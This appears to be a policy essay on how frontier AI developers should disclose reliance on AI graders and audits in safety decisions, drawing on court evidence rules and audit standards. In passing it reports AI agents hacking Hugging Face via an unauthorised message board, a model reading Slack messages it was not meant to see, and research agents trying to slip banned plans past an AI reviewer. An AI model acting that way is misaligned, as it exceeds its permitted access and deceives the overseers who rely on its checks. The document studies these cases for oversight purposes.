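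Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry and vouch for what they sign. In October 2026, another federal rules committee considered whether to add an AI certification to the rule. According to Baker Botts, the committee's agenda materials recommended against the change because the existing rule already gave courts the tools they needed.

A judge can learn little about a filing's reliability from a bare declaration that AI was used. A lawyer who asked a chatbot to correct the punctuation and one who had it write the whole argument could truthfully make the same declaration. It does not show how often the system makes mistakes or which parts of its work the lawyer checked. A filing written without AI can also be wrong. The judge can at least look up a cited case, but a safety regulator told that "AI assisted in this assessment" has no similar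 way to check whether a model is hiding a dangerous goal.

The instructions given to an AI can reveal far more than the fact that it was used. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes a Texas lawsuit over a fatal factory explosion, in which about 350 pages of ChatGPT history emerged during the deposition of an engineer who was an expert for the manufacturer 3M. In one prompt, he had asked it to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The jury assigned 3M 30% of the fault, though it might have done so anyway. A true declaration that the engineer had used ChatGPT would have concealed that he had given it the conclusion in advance. A developer could make the same mistake by asking a grader to explain why a model is safe, and naming the grader would not reveal that mistake.

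Courts are still deciding when the other side may see an expert's AI prompts and drafts. In a Connecticut case against Shell, a magistrate judge ordered the plaintiff to hand over the prompts its expert had used, treating them as part of the expert's method, but the order is on hold while a district judge reviews it. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *Rule 26 Expert Discovery* (2026) says an AI-written report may count as a protected draft if the expert substantially participated in preparing it, rather than adopting the AI's analysis afterwards.

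Ontario may require this kind of detail from the start. Its Civil Rules Committee has proposed that parties using AI-generated evidence disclose the system, its training methods and the prompts, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026). The proposal was awaiting the Attorney General's approval in November. The Toronto Lawyers' Association had argued that courts could apply the existing rules to AI evidence, much as the US Justice Department argues.

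### How auditors answer for their tools

Company auditors can use a machine's output without first persuading a judge. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of companies listed in the United States and inspects the firms that carry them out. In June 2024 it adopted amendments on technology-assisted analysis, in which auditors use software to examine electronic records. The amendments apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so for most companies they first apply to the 2026 audit.

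Suppose an auditor uses software to match 400,000 sales invoices against shipping records and bank payments, and the software flags 900 that don't match. The auditor has to establish that the underlying data are reliable. If the company produced the shipping records, the auditor tests whether they are accurate and complete, or tests the company's controls over their accuracy and completeness. The bank data came from outside but reached the auditor through the company, so the auditor has to understand how the company received and stored them, and must either check whether the company changed them or test its controls over the process.

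The amendments require less proof about the software itself. They set no minimum accuracy and require no separate validation report. The auditor has to design a procedure that achieves its purpose, and if one analysis serves two purposes, such as looking for risks and testing the sales figure, it has to achieve both. The audit firm's quality control system is supposed to address whether the firm's tools work.

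The auditor then investigates the 900 flagged invoices. Beyond correcting any errors, the auditor has to consider whether the flags reveal a misstatement, a weakness in the company's controls, or a risk that the audit plan had missed or underrated, and whether the plan should change. Even if all 900 have satisfactory explanations, the auditor can't project that result onto the other 399,100, because the software picked the 900 for looking unusual.

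One person, the engagement partner, is responsible for the whole audit, and US firms must publicly disclose that partner's name. The partner must also ensure that the team documents its work well enough for another experienced auditor to follow. The PCAOB can fine or bar a partner who fails to supervise an audit properly, so blaming the software would be a weak defence.

The amendments do not set separate rules for generative AI. In July 2024, after speaking to audit firms, PCAOB staff reported that the firms were using it mainly for administration and research and still expected people to supervise the work. In June 2025 the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, published guidance on AI and a review of automated tools at the country's six largest audit firms. The review found that the firms were not formally measuring how those tools affected audit quality. UK audit partners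 also answer for their work, but that had not been enough to make the firms find out how well their tools performed.

### Which rule a safety regulator could borrow

Rule 707 would allow machine-generated evidence only with proof that it is reliable. The PCAOB's standards let auditors choose their tools but hold a named professional responsible for the result. A frontier developer would have to prove that its AI-generated safety conclusions are reliable under the first approach, and name a professional responsible for them under the second.

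In Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 scored about 2,400 investigations. Under a rule like 707, Anthropic could not have counted those scores in favour of release until it had shown that Opus 4.5 graded similar transcripts reliably. It would have needed transcripts for which people had independently established the right answer, and figures for how often Opus 4.5 missed problems and raised false alarms. The "dozens of hours" of human review that Anthropic cited would have been a start, but probably not enough without a rate of disagreement.

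Anthropic could have met this standard for some risks. For example, experts can read a transcript and judge whether a model gave real help with a weapon. But developers lack confirmed cases of hidden dangerous goals on which to test a grader, so a strict regulator might exclude all automated tests for that risk. In court, a party may lose its case if evidence it needs is excluded. A frontier developer, however, needs no approval to release a model, so excluding its evidence would have little effect unless the regulator could also act against a developer whose remaining evidence was too weak. The EU AI Office comes closest to having this power, since it could give no weight to an unvalidated grader when deciding whether a developer has met its duties under Article 55.

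A safety regulator would also need to apply the standard only to reassuring results, a distinction Rule 707 would not make. If a grader of unknown accuracy reports that a model is sabotaging research, the developer should investigate immediately instead of waiting for a validation study.

The audit approach would be easier to introduce because it does not require approval before release. A developer would name a person responsible for each AI-graded assessment. That person would confirm that the transcripts came from the right version of the model and that none were missing, investigate what the grader flagged, and consider what it might have passed by mistake. In a few days, one person could read the 107 serious flags from OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor. Anthropic's internal monitoring flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and reading them all at five minutes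 each would take about 8,300 hours a week, the full-time work of more than 200 people. A regulator would have to specify which flags need a human reader, and the named person would be responsible for any AI system that sorted the others.

Holding an audit partner responsible works partly because the partner belongs to a separate firm and the PCAOB inspects the work. A developer's head of safety is an employee of the company that wants to release the model, and no regulator routinely inspects the assessments. Requiring someone to sign an assessment also does not enable them to notice errors that look right to reviewers, the kind Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-made research to contain.

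Still, the audit approach is the better one to borrow first. New York's RAISE Act 2.0 bill already proposes that a senior officer certify a developer's filings, and the same officer could fill the expert's role in the revised Rule 707. If a release could not be justified without a grader's reassuring scores, the officer would have to explain to the regulator why those scores were reliable and provide the grader's error rates. An officer who could not do so would have to justify the release with other evidence.

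## When a safety decision relies on AI-generated conclusions

A law requiring developers to disclose their reliance on AI-generated safety conclusions would need a test for reliance. If the test were too broad, nearly every decision would trigger a disclosure and a regulator would learn little from any of them, but a test that was too narrow would allow a developer to let an AI make the judgement that mattered without having to disclose it.

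### Any use, share of the evidence, and human checking

The simplest test would require disclosure whenever a developer used AI at all. This would cover almost all of a developer's work, even asking a chatbot to relabel the axes of a chart. According to Mint, more than 90% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August was at or above the level Epoch AI calls "collaborates", where an AI can do large portions of a task under close human direction. Disclosure that covered so much work would not help a regulator identify the few safety findings that needed a closer look.

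A test based on AI's share of the evidence would apply only if AI had produced more than, say, half of it. Suppose people run 990 tests of whether a model helps with weapons and hacking, and an AI runs 10 tests for hidden goals. The AI's share is 1%, but it supplied all the developer's evidence about hidden goals. The share also depends on what is counted. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one July week went to safety. It warned that the measure was imperfect because some safety research depends more on human expertise, as Business Today reported. A count based on computing power would exaggerate AI's share wherever people contribute mainly by thinking. The FDA's idea of model influence does not depend on such counts.

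Another test would exempt AI work that a person had checked, but the investigation of a hacking incident shows how much this could miss. In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' actions in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both safety non-profits. They had six days at OpenAI and far more material than they could read.

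Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes the assessors' admission that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgement was significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Three experienced people directed the agents and caught some of their mistakes, so an exemption for checked work might have covered the whole analysis. But the assessors said they could not have done it without AI. They disclosed this voluntarily, and their disclosure was more useful than what any of these three tests would have required.

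### The removal test in numbers

The removal test is whether the decision would still meet the developer's own standard without the AI-produced evidence. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is dangerous and will release it only if the chance is 1% or less.

The calculation is easier in odds. A 10% chance that the model is dangerous means odds of 1 to 9. People run a test that a dangerous model would be a quarter as likely to pass as a safe one. The model passes, which divides the odds by 4. They are now 1 to 36, or 2.7%. An AI then runs an audit that a dangerous model would be a tenth as likely to pass. The model passes again, the odds fall to 1 to 360, or 0.28%, and the developer releases it.

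The decision relies on the audit, because without it the chance would return to 2.7%. It also relies on the human-run test, because with the audit alone the chance would be 1.1%. A developer can therefore rely on AI and still need evidence that people produced.

With the same numbers, the audit had to divide the odds that the model was dangerous by at least 2.75 to bring the chance down to 1%. If safe models always pass, the release was justified as long as the audit missed no more than about 36% of dangerous models. A developer that has never measured its grader's error rate cannot tell whether its audit was good enough.

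### Two audits from one source

Suppose the developer adds a second AI audit as strong as the first. Without both audits, the chance returns to 2.7% and the developer could not release the model. If the developer removes only one, the other keeps the chance at 0.28%, so a test that removes one piece of evidence at a time would wrongly indicate that the decision relied on neither audit. The test therefore works only if the developer removes all the evidence from a common AI source together.

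| Evidence counted | Chance that the model is dangerous | Within the 1% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | No |
| Human-run test | 2.7% | No |
| One AI audit | 1.1% | No |
| Human-run test and one AI audit | 0.28% | Yes |
| Human-run test and two AI audits with independent errors | 0.03% | Yes |
| Human-run test and two AI audits with the same errors | 0.28% | Yes |

The developer can multiply the results of the two audits together only if the second audit catches nine in ten of the dangerous models that the first missed. That would give odds of 1 to 3,600, or a chance of 0.03%. If both audits use the same grader, and the grader cannot recognise a certain kind of deception, the second audit might catch none of those models. The chance would then stay at 0.28%, ten times as high, which is within the 1% limit but above a limit of 0.1%.

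Something similar happened in the Hugging Face investigation. According to Semafor, one AI analyst failed to clearly identify an attacker's use of stolen credentials as malicious. A second AI analyst then suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", a reference to the message board where the agents were planning the attack.

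Some common sources of error are harder to spot than a shared grader. Bowkis and colleagues point to reward models, which score a model's outputs during training and can pass their biases on to it. They add that a group of studies can share a weakness even when no two of them seem related.

A regulator could ask the developer to reassess its decision without any AI-produced evidence. If the decision still met the standard, it would not rely on AI. Otherwise, the developer could restore the evidence from one family of models at a time to find out which sources the decision needed. A developer that wanted to count two graders as separate sources should have to show how often both miss the same planted problems.

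### Signed summaries and AI-written test code

Suppose people ran every test, an AI summarised the results, and the head of safety signed the summary. If she had read the results herself, or a colleague who had read them vouched for the summary, removing it would not change the basis for her decision. If nobody had checked the summary against the results, it would be her only basis, even if the tests would have justified the decision. The removal test should therefore apply to the evidence people actually considered, not the best argument someone could assemble afterwards. Otherwise a developer could defend almost any unchecked summary by pointing to the files behind it. An accurate summary can also mislead. If it said an action had "approval from the board", the head of safety would probably think of the company's directors, even if the phrase referred to a different board.

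AI-written test code needs different treatment. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its systems. If a developer had to exclude every result that depended on AI-written code, it might have almost no evidence left, even if people had designed the tests and read the results.

When an AI writes the code that scores a safety test, how the result is classified should depend on whether the developer has a reason, independent of that AI, to trust the code. If the code counts every conversation that crashes as a pass, a person who sees a 98% pass rate has no reason to suspect a problem. Running the code on a few conversations with known outcomes, including a crash, would expose the error. If people have done this, or have carefully reviewed the code, the result can count as human-checked evidence. Otherwise,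 it should go with the rest of the AI-produced evidence.

The review has to be thorough, which takes time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Code that works perfectly can still contain questionable choices. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* describes the company's November warning that test results can depend on whether questions are multiple-choice and on the order of the answers. An AI that writes a test may make both choices without being asked. Anthropic recommends documenting how each test was set up and comparing AI graders with human experts.

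### When AI invents the safety method

A developer could also use AI to invent a way to make models safer and leave the testing to people. The best evidence on this is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), in which AI agents worked on ten known faults.

For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent proposed a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate evaluator then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. The score was a geometric mean of how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed on each benchmark, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero.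 The agents never saw the test questions. Their best methods also worked on a held-back benchmark that the agents never saw.

The best methods closed as little as 26% of the gap for telling users what they want to hear and as much as 96% for exploiting a flawed measure of success. For deception, they closed 82%.

The models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods still passed the study's check for lost abilities because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

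The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people, who averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven faults that people worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. This comparison favours the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of their lead could be luck.

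People did some of the important checking. Before accepting a benchmark, they read about 25 of its questions and 25 responses to check that the answers were correct and that the benchmark tested the intended behaviour. But Claude Opus 4.8 approved the agents' code, AI graders scored some of the benchmarks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran and scored the follow-up audits.

AI monitors also looked for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, which includes only the cheating they recognised. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. In eight, an agent had tried to get a banned plan past the AI reviewer. None of the 39 became a method that the study reported.

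Under the removal test, a developer that used one of these methods would not be relying on AI-produced evidence just because an AI had thought of the method. The FDA's draft treats AI-discovered molecules similarly. If people had validated the benchmarks and simple rules had scored them, the developer could remove the rest and still have evidence that the method worked. But it would be relying on AI if it also needed the audits to show that the improvement extended beyond the benchmarks.

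In the final experiment, which was closer to a real release, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Its best attempt used around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. Both figures came from automated audits, so a developer that released the model based on the 65% result would have no other evidence of its alignment. Chen and colleagues caution that the result covers only the ten faults and does not show that the model is aligned overall.

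### Where help turns into deference

*Automation collapse*, an essay on automating safety research, describes four levels of automation. At the lowest level, people design a safety method and let AI fill in details they are confident cannot make it unsafe. At the second, AI designs the method and people judge it by experimental results. At the third, people also check the AI's reasoning and the experiments it has designed. At the highest level, deference, people trust the AI to know when it is right and do not check its work.

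The essay argues that judging an AI-designed method by its results does not avoid the need to trust the AI, because good results are reassuring only if an unsafe method would have produced bad ones. People can examine what the AI did and work out why the method should be safe, but then they are checking its reasoning. Otherwise they need their own argument that the tests would catch an unsafe model, and that argument deserves as much scrutiny as it would for a method designed by people. It would have to address the possibility that a long piece of AI work is unsafe as a whole even though every step looks safe, as well as mistakes that reviewers repeat however often they are asked.

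An AI's reasoning can be hard to check even when its evidence is genuine. For example, an AI could reword a harmless prompt until one version made a mostly well-behaved model misbehave. That version might look like an ordinary request, even though users would almost never write it. A reviewer who did not know how the AI had found the prompt could conclude that the model was much more dangerous than it was.

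A decision can rely on AI even when people don't defer to it. Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 involved too much human work to count as deference. But Anthropic still relied on the AI grader's scores if it could not have justified the release without them.

Carlsmith uses "hand-off" for the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring the safety or quality of automated research. Humans can keep that role without approving every step if they evaluate the work as it appears, have the time and ability to find problems, and step in when they find one. A reviewer who has five minutes to approve a week of AI research is deferring to the AI, even if the company calls this a review in its procedures.

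Carlsmith also distinguishes between judging a piece of work and judging the process that produced it. People who review a colleague's research often have good reason to believe the colleague is trying to do it well, but similar evidence about an AI may be harder to obtain. A developer that defers to an AI depends almost entirely on its judgement of the process. It should therefore disclose deference separately from reliance, because readers would need to know why it trusts the AI as well as what the AI found.

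### When AI decides what to investigate

An AI could influence a safety decision without producing any of the test results. Anthropic says its employees progress from carrying out assigned tasks to deciding which problems are worth working on. If an AI decided which safety problems were worth working on, people could run every test themselves and still miss a danger that the AI had dismissed.

The removal test can cover this case if the AI's choice counts as a conclusion. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that human-run tests leave a 0.2% chance of each of four dangers. The total is at most 0.8%, within the 1% limit. The developer's experts had given a fifth danger a 0.5% chance, but an AI concluded that it was not worth testing. Without that conclusion, the total could be as high as 1.3%, which is over the limit, so the decision relies on the AI.

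This works only if people made their own list of dangers first. If the AI drew up the list, a danger it left out might have no estimate. The developer should then simply disclose that an AI chose what to investigate. The same problem can arise when people have more research than they can read. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an AI could select a few key papers for the overall assessment. This would make the evidence easier to combine, but people would have to trust the AI's judgement about which papers mattered.

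The test also misses AI warnings that people overruled, because removing a warning makes the case for release look stronger. A disclosure rule would need a separate question about unfavourable findings.

### Decisions without a numerical limit

Developers seldom have a limit as clear as 1%. Anthropic called the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", which can't be divided by 10 the way a numerical estimate can. But outsiders can still judge whether the evidence supports such a conclusion. METR did so when it found Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate, partly because Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could automate all of it.

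A reviewer could assess whether the evidence adequately supports the decision, then repeat the assessment without the parts that AI produced. If the support is adequate only with those parts included, the decision relies on AI. Reviewers might disagree about a borderline case, as they might about the original decision.

A vague standard makes it easier for a developer to claim that it would have released the model even without the AI-generated conclusion. A regulator could presume reliance unless the developer shows that its decision would pass the removal test. The developer should also set its pass mark before testing.

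The developer might still exaggerate the value of its human-run tests. In the worked example, it would have to claim that the human-run test divided the odds by 11 instead of 4, meaning a dangerous model would have at most a 9% chance of passing. An outside evaluator with enough access could check that claim. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give embedded evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. OpenAI's arrangements look weaker, since Mother Jones reports that the company can often choose which of its staff the assessors speak to.

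A more serious objection is that every important safety decision may soon rely on AI. Substantial human evidence still supports some decisions. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that OpenAI combines automated tests with expert reviews, and that specialist teams at Google DeepMind try to break through its models' safeguards by hand. Anthropic's decision about biological weapons also drew heavily on experts. For alignment, where AI does much more of the testing, every important decision may already rely on AI.

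If every decision counted as relying on AI-generated conclusions, a regulator would learn very little from a simple yes. It would still be useful to know how much the estimated risk rises when AI-produced evidence is excluded. A release whose estimated risk rises from 0.28% to 2.7% depends on that evidence much more than one whose risk rises to 1.1%. The developer would also have to identify the audits or conclusions that made the difference, but could leave out minor uses of AI, such as a chatbot relabelling a chart.

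## What to report, and whether to the public or only to regulators

A developer could describe AI's part in a safety decision in a page or two. Most of the entries would be names, counts or percentages, and few would reveal anything sensitive.

### What the disclosure would contain

The developer would first list the AI-generated conclusions that affected the decision, such as "the model shows no sign of sabotage". The list should include an AI's choices about what to test, and identify any conclusion that staff accepted without checking the work behind it.

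For each conclusion, the developer would name the AI and its exact version, and say how it is related to the model under test, for example whether it is the same model, a predecessor or a competitor's model. A reader who learns that one model wrote a test, graded it and summarised the results can treat all three steps as a single source of error. The developer would also report the AI's instructions, because the name alone would not distinguish the engineer who asked ChatGPT to show that 3M was 0% at fault from someone who asked it an open question.

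The developer should describe human checks mainly in numbers, because "staff reviewed the results" could mean that someone read 24 flagged transcripts or all 2,000. The developer would report how many outputs reviewers read, how they chose them, how long they had, and whether they saw the AI's score before forming their own view.

To measure error rates, a developer can compare the AI's judgements with people's, or plant known flaws and count how many the AI finds. Suppose the developer plants 50 transcripts containing sabotage and the AI flags 45. The catch rate is 90%, though with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be from 78% to 97%. Suppose the AI also flags 3% of harmless transcripts. If 50 of 10,000 real transcripts contain sabotage, it will flag about 45 of those and about 300 harmless ones, so only about 13% of its flags will be correct. A regulator who knew the catch rate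 but not the false-alarm rate could badly misinterpret the total number of flags.

The developer should also report disagreements and failed runs, because it could otherwise discard results it disliked. Suppose three graders each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. A developer that used all three and published only the most favourable result would clear the model 49% of the time. The disclosure should therefore include the number of graders the developer tried, the number of runs that crashed, and any AI warning that staff overruled.

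The last entry would be the result of the removal test, including which AI-produced evidence made the difference.

### Three proposals from 2026

Researchers published three relevant proposals in 2026. All three mainly concern AI research or the internal use of AI, so their questions about safety evidence appear among many others.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 questions in four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. The questions cover any model whose work helps shape the company's AI development, including evaluations, whether or not customers can use it. They would therefore have covered Claude Opus 4.5 when it graded Opus 4.6.

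Questions about capabilities cover internal models' benchmark scores, how those models relate to public ones, and what share of the company's computing power they use. The answers could alert competitors to a new training run, so a developer could first tell only regulators and auditors which family a model belongs to, then publish the information after a short delay. It could also publish a summary of its computing figures and give the exact amounts only in confidential reports.

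Questions about usage cover the tasks that models perform, how long they work without human direction, and how many changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. Developers would give the public a general description and trusted outsiders the details, to protect proprietary methods. Among safety mitigations, Charnock and colleagues distinguish training practices that shape a model's behaviour, which reveal few weaknesses when disclosed, from safeguards such as monitors, whose details could help someone evade them. Developers would send the sensitive details through the secure channels that auditors use in other industries.

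Governance questions cover who can use the models, what uses the company prohibits and how it responds to worrying behaviour. The main concern about sharing this information is embarrassment, so reviewers could agree to keep their findings confidential. Charnock and colleagues concede that a regulator could still find a company's practices inadequate, but they think companies benefit from discovering weaknesses early.

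One of their four highest-priority questions is what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how. The question would be much more useful here if it also covered evaluation software, because a company could review every change to its training code and none to its safety tests. They recommend a report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change, but let companies decide which answers to publish.

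*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, several of which concern the "oversight gap" between the human oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. The metric closest to measuring reliance is a staff survey about high-stakes decisions, such as whether to deploy a model. Staff would record whether an AI supplied analysis, drafted the decision memo, raised a risk that changed the decision, or made a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes. They would also rate how crucial the AI was and describe the oversight it received. Chan and colleagues warn that the ratings would be subjective and that staff might understate AI's role to protect their reputations. A rating of "very important" would also not show whether the decision could have stood without the AI.

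Another of their metrics would show whether human checks work. A company would take random samples of AI-generated output, such as code changes and analyses of experiments, and record any defects, their severity, when staff found them and what review the work had received. If staff found most defects only after review, readers would have good reason to doubt the phrase "human-checked". Defects would be hard to measure because people disagree about what counts as one in an analysis, and checks designed for human errors may miss those made by AI.

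Companies would also report how often their oversight catches deliberate sabotage in controlled tests, how often AI systems try to subvert real work, how much time researchers spend on oversight, and which actions an AI may take without human approval. Chan and colleagues rate the list of permitted actions as the easiest of these to produce. They consider the survey on high-stakes decisions highly sensitive. For that survey and for subversion incidents, they recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide totals. Totals would show a trend, but a regulator could not use them to decide which company's safety finding to question. With so few frontier developers, a company could also subtract its own figure from the total and learn something about its competitors.

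The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has the most useful proposal on the quality of evidence. Its *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) organises a risk report around whether a model has the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. A developer that uses AI monitors would report what fraction of known bad behaviours the monitors catch and how often they raise false alarms. It would also describe AI's role in deployment decisions. A technical annex would contain the prompts and scoring criteria for every evaluation.

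Delaney and colleagues also want developers to present the strongest counterarguments to their own conclusions and to explain why they left any evidence out. The duty to explain omissions would help with a weakness in both SB 53 and the EU Code, because a developer that never checked its grader would have to explain why it had no error rate to report. But the report covers only deliberate misbehaviour by AI systems or people. It excludes accidental failures, such as wrong code on a task beyond a model's abilities, which account for many of the errors that Bowkis and colleagues worry about.

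### What the law lets developers withhold

SB 53 lets a developer redact documents it publishes under the act when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. According to the text on AGORA, the developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

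A developer would struggle to argue that the name of a grader it already sells is a trade secret. It could more easily justify redacting a list of the deceptions the grader fails to detect. But SB 53 requires only summaries of assessments, so a developer can usually leave such details out and have no redaction to describe or justify.

Journalists cannot obtain the summaries of internal-use assessments through public-records requests, and within the Office of Emergency Services only staff with a specific need to know may read them. From 2027, the Office must publish an annual report with anonymised information about critical safety incidents, but SB 53 does not require a similar report on the summaries. If every developer's summary showed that people had almost stopped checking AI graders, Californians might never learn of it.

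In Europe, the AI Office receives a Model Report with almost no redactions, but Measure 10.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to publish a summary only if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine their safeguards. The summary includes high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, but it need not explain how the developer scored its tests.

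A signatory has to decide whether publication is necessary. Publication could improve the assessment of the risk, because outside researchers might notice a grading error that the AI Office missed. But the signatory could reasonably reply that the Office already has the full report and can consult experts itself. If the signatory does publish, it could give the result of an AI-graded test without the grader's error rate and still fairly claim to have given a high-level description.

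### Reasons not to publish everything

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that companies sometimes need to limit disclosure to protect trade secrets. For AI-graded tests, the most valuable secrets are probably the instructions and scenarios. Anthropic's researchers spent many person-days writing scenarios for the Opus 4.6 audit, and a competitor could copy them in minutes. Competitors would gain much less from learning that people had read 100 of the transcripts.

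Security is a stronger reason to withhold certain details. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which informed SB 53, concludes that companies can publish general information about risks without undermining security. It recommends more care with specific vulnerabilities, including advance notice to those who can fix them. A catch rate of 90% is general information because it does not show which 10% the grader misses. A statement that the grader overlooks sabotage hidden in code comments would reveal a specific vulnerability.

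Future models might also learn from published test details, because developers train models on large amounts of public text. A model that had learned a grader's scoring rules might score well without behaving any better. Delaney and colleagues advise companies redacting a report to consider that a misbehaving AI might gain access to it, though they think developers can generally control what enters a model's training and working context.

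A developer's own AI agents work inside the company, so they might read a report withheld from the public without permission, as GPT-6 Astra did with Slack messages in a simulated task. A developer should therefore restrict its models' access to the grader's instructions, whether or not it publishes them.

Publication might also encourage competitors to automate faster, and Charnock and colleagues warn that public evidence of a large shift in computing power towards internal use could do this. The concern applies mainly to figures about the pace of AI research, which a disclosure about safety evidence doesn't need to include. Publishing how much humans check could also weaken those checks, because a developer could point to a competitor that checks even less and argue that its own practice is good enough. But it could also encourage companies to check more than their competitors do, and it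 is unclear which effect would be stronger.

Finally, a company that expects to publish an embarrassing result may avoid looking for it. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, found that most do not publicly acknowledge any. It argues that those that disclose risks gain little credit and may invite criticism, because disclosure is not yet the norm. This is a reason to require every developer to measure and publish the same few figures, so that a company could not avoid criticism by leaving its grader untested.

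### Reasons not to tell only the regulator

A confidential report is useful only if someone at the regulator can evaluate it, as Delaney and colleagues acknowledge. Staff would need to recognise, for instance, when a high agreement rate means little because misbehaviour is rare. California's Office of Emergency Services is not a specialist AI regulator, and the EU AI Office has limited capacity for such work.

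*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* considers it low-risk to give sensitive commercial information to a government that can keep it secure. Keeping it secure would be hard in this case, because a regulator holding a list of every company's grading weaknesses would attract hackers. The regulator should therefore collect only the details it intends to use.

Confidentiality also prevents outsiders from correcting mistakes. Anyone who reads the Opus 4.6 system card can see that two captions name different graders and ask Anthropic which is right. If only a regulator had the card, the correction would depend on one official noticing the discrepancy. The California report argues that public transparency makes accountability much more likely, because governments, journalists, civil society and academics can act on the information.

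The public also needs some way to judge the regulator. An agency could receive four quarterly reports showing a steady fall in human checks and do nothing, and nobody outside could object. Published figures would let people ask why the agency had not acted. They would also help investors and customers. *Unmitigated?* points out that these groups cannot tell a company that manages its AI risks well but does not report on them from one that does not manage them at all.

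Outside reviewers offer a middle course. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators working inside a company publish detailed reports at least quarterly and state whether any redactions are material to their conclusions.

### Who should receive each item

The strongest objections to publication concern a few details, so a disclosure rule could separate those from the rest. In the table below, the regulator would also receive everything the public receives.

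| Item | Recipient | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusions that an AI reached, and any that staff did not check | Public | Readers learn which findings to question |
| The AI's name, exact version and relation to the tested model | Public, after a delay if the AI is unreleased | Developers already publish some of these names |
| The AI's instructions and scoring rules | Regulator | Competitors could copy them and future models could learn from them |
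| Number of outputs people read, and how they chose them | Public | The figures reveal nothing about the test's content |
| Overall catch and false-alarm rates | Public | Readers can judge the result without learning what the AI misses |
| Error rates for each type of misbehaviour | Regulator | The breakdown could help someone evade the grader |
| Number of failed runs, discarded graders and overruled AI warnings | Public | A developer would find it harder to publish only favourable results |
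| Content of disagreements and overruled warnings | Regulator | They may describe weaknesses that the developer has not fixed |
| Whether the decision relied on AI-produced evidence, and which evidence | Public | This is the main fact that a general description of testing can hide |
| Estimated risk with and without that evidence | Regulator | The estimates depend on assumptions that experts need to question |
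| Transcripts, code and logs | Inspection on request | They are too long for routine reading and may contain private or dangerous information |

If rules fixed which figures are public, a developer could not move an unflattering one into the confidential part of the report. But publishing error rates would give developers a reason to plant flaws that are easy to find. To counter this, the regulator or an outside evaluator could supply some of the flaws, and the developer would report the grader's results on those separately.

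Dividing disclosure this way can also mislead the public. If the public sees an overall catch rate of 90% but not the breakdown, it may not learn that the grader catches nearly every request for help with weapons and almost no hidden sabotage. The regulator should therefore be able to require a public warning when the overall figure is misleading about the risk that matters most.

### Applying the list to Claude Opus 4.6

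Anthropic's paragraph about letting Opus 4.6 debug its own evaluations would complete only part of this disclosure.

| Item | What Anthropic disclosed | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated conclusions | The model debugged evaluation software, analysed results and fixed problems | Which tests it worked on, and whether its analysis became a published finding |
| The AI and its relation to the tested model | Opus 4.6, working through Claude Code, helped evaluate itself | Which pre-release version did the work |
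| Instructions | Nothing specific | What staff asked it to do, and whether they suggested an expected result |
| Human checks | A warning that staff may accept code they do not fully understand | How many changes anyone reviewed, and how thoroughly |
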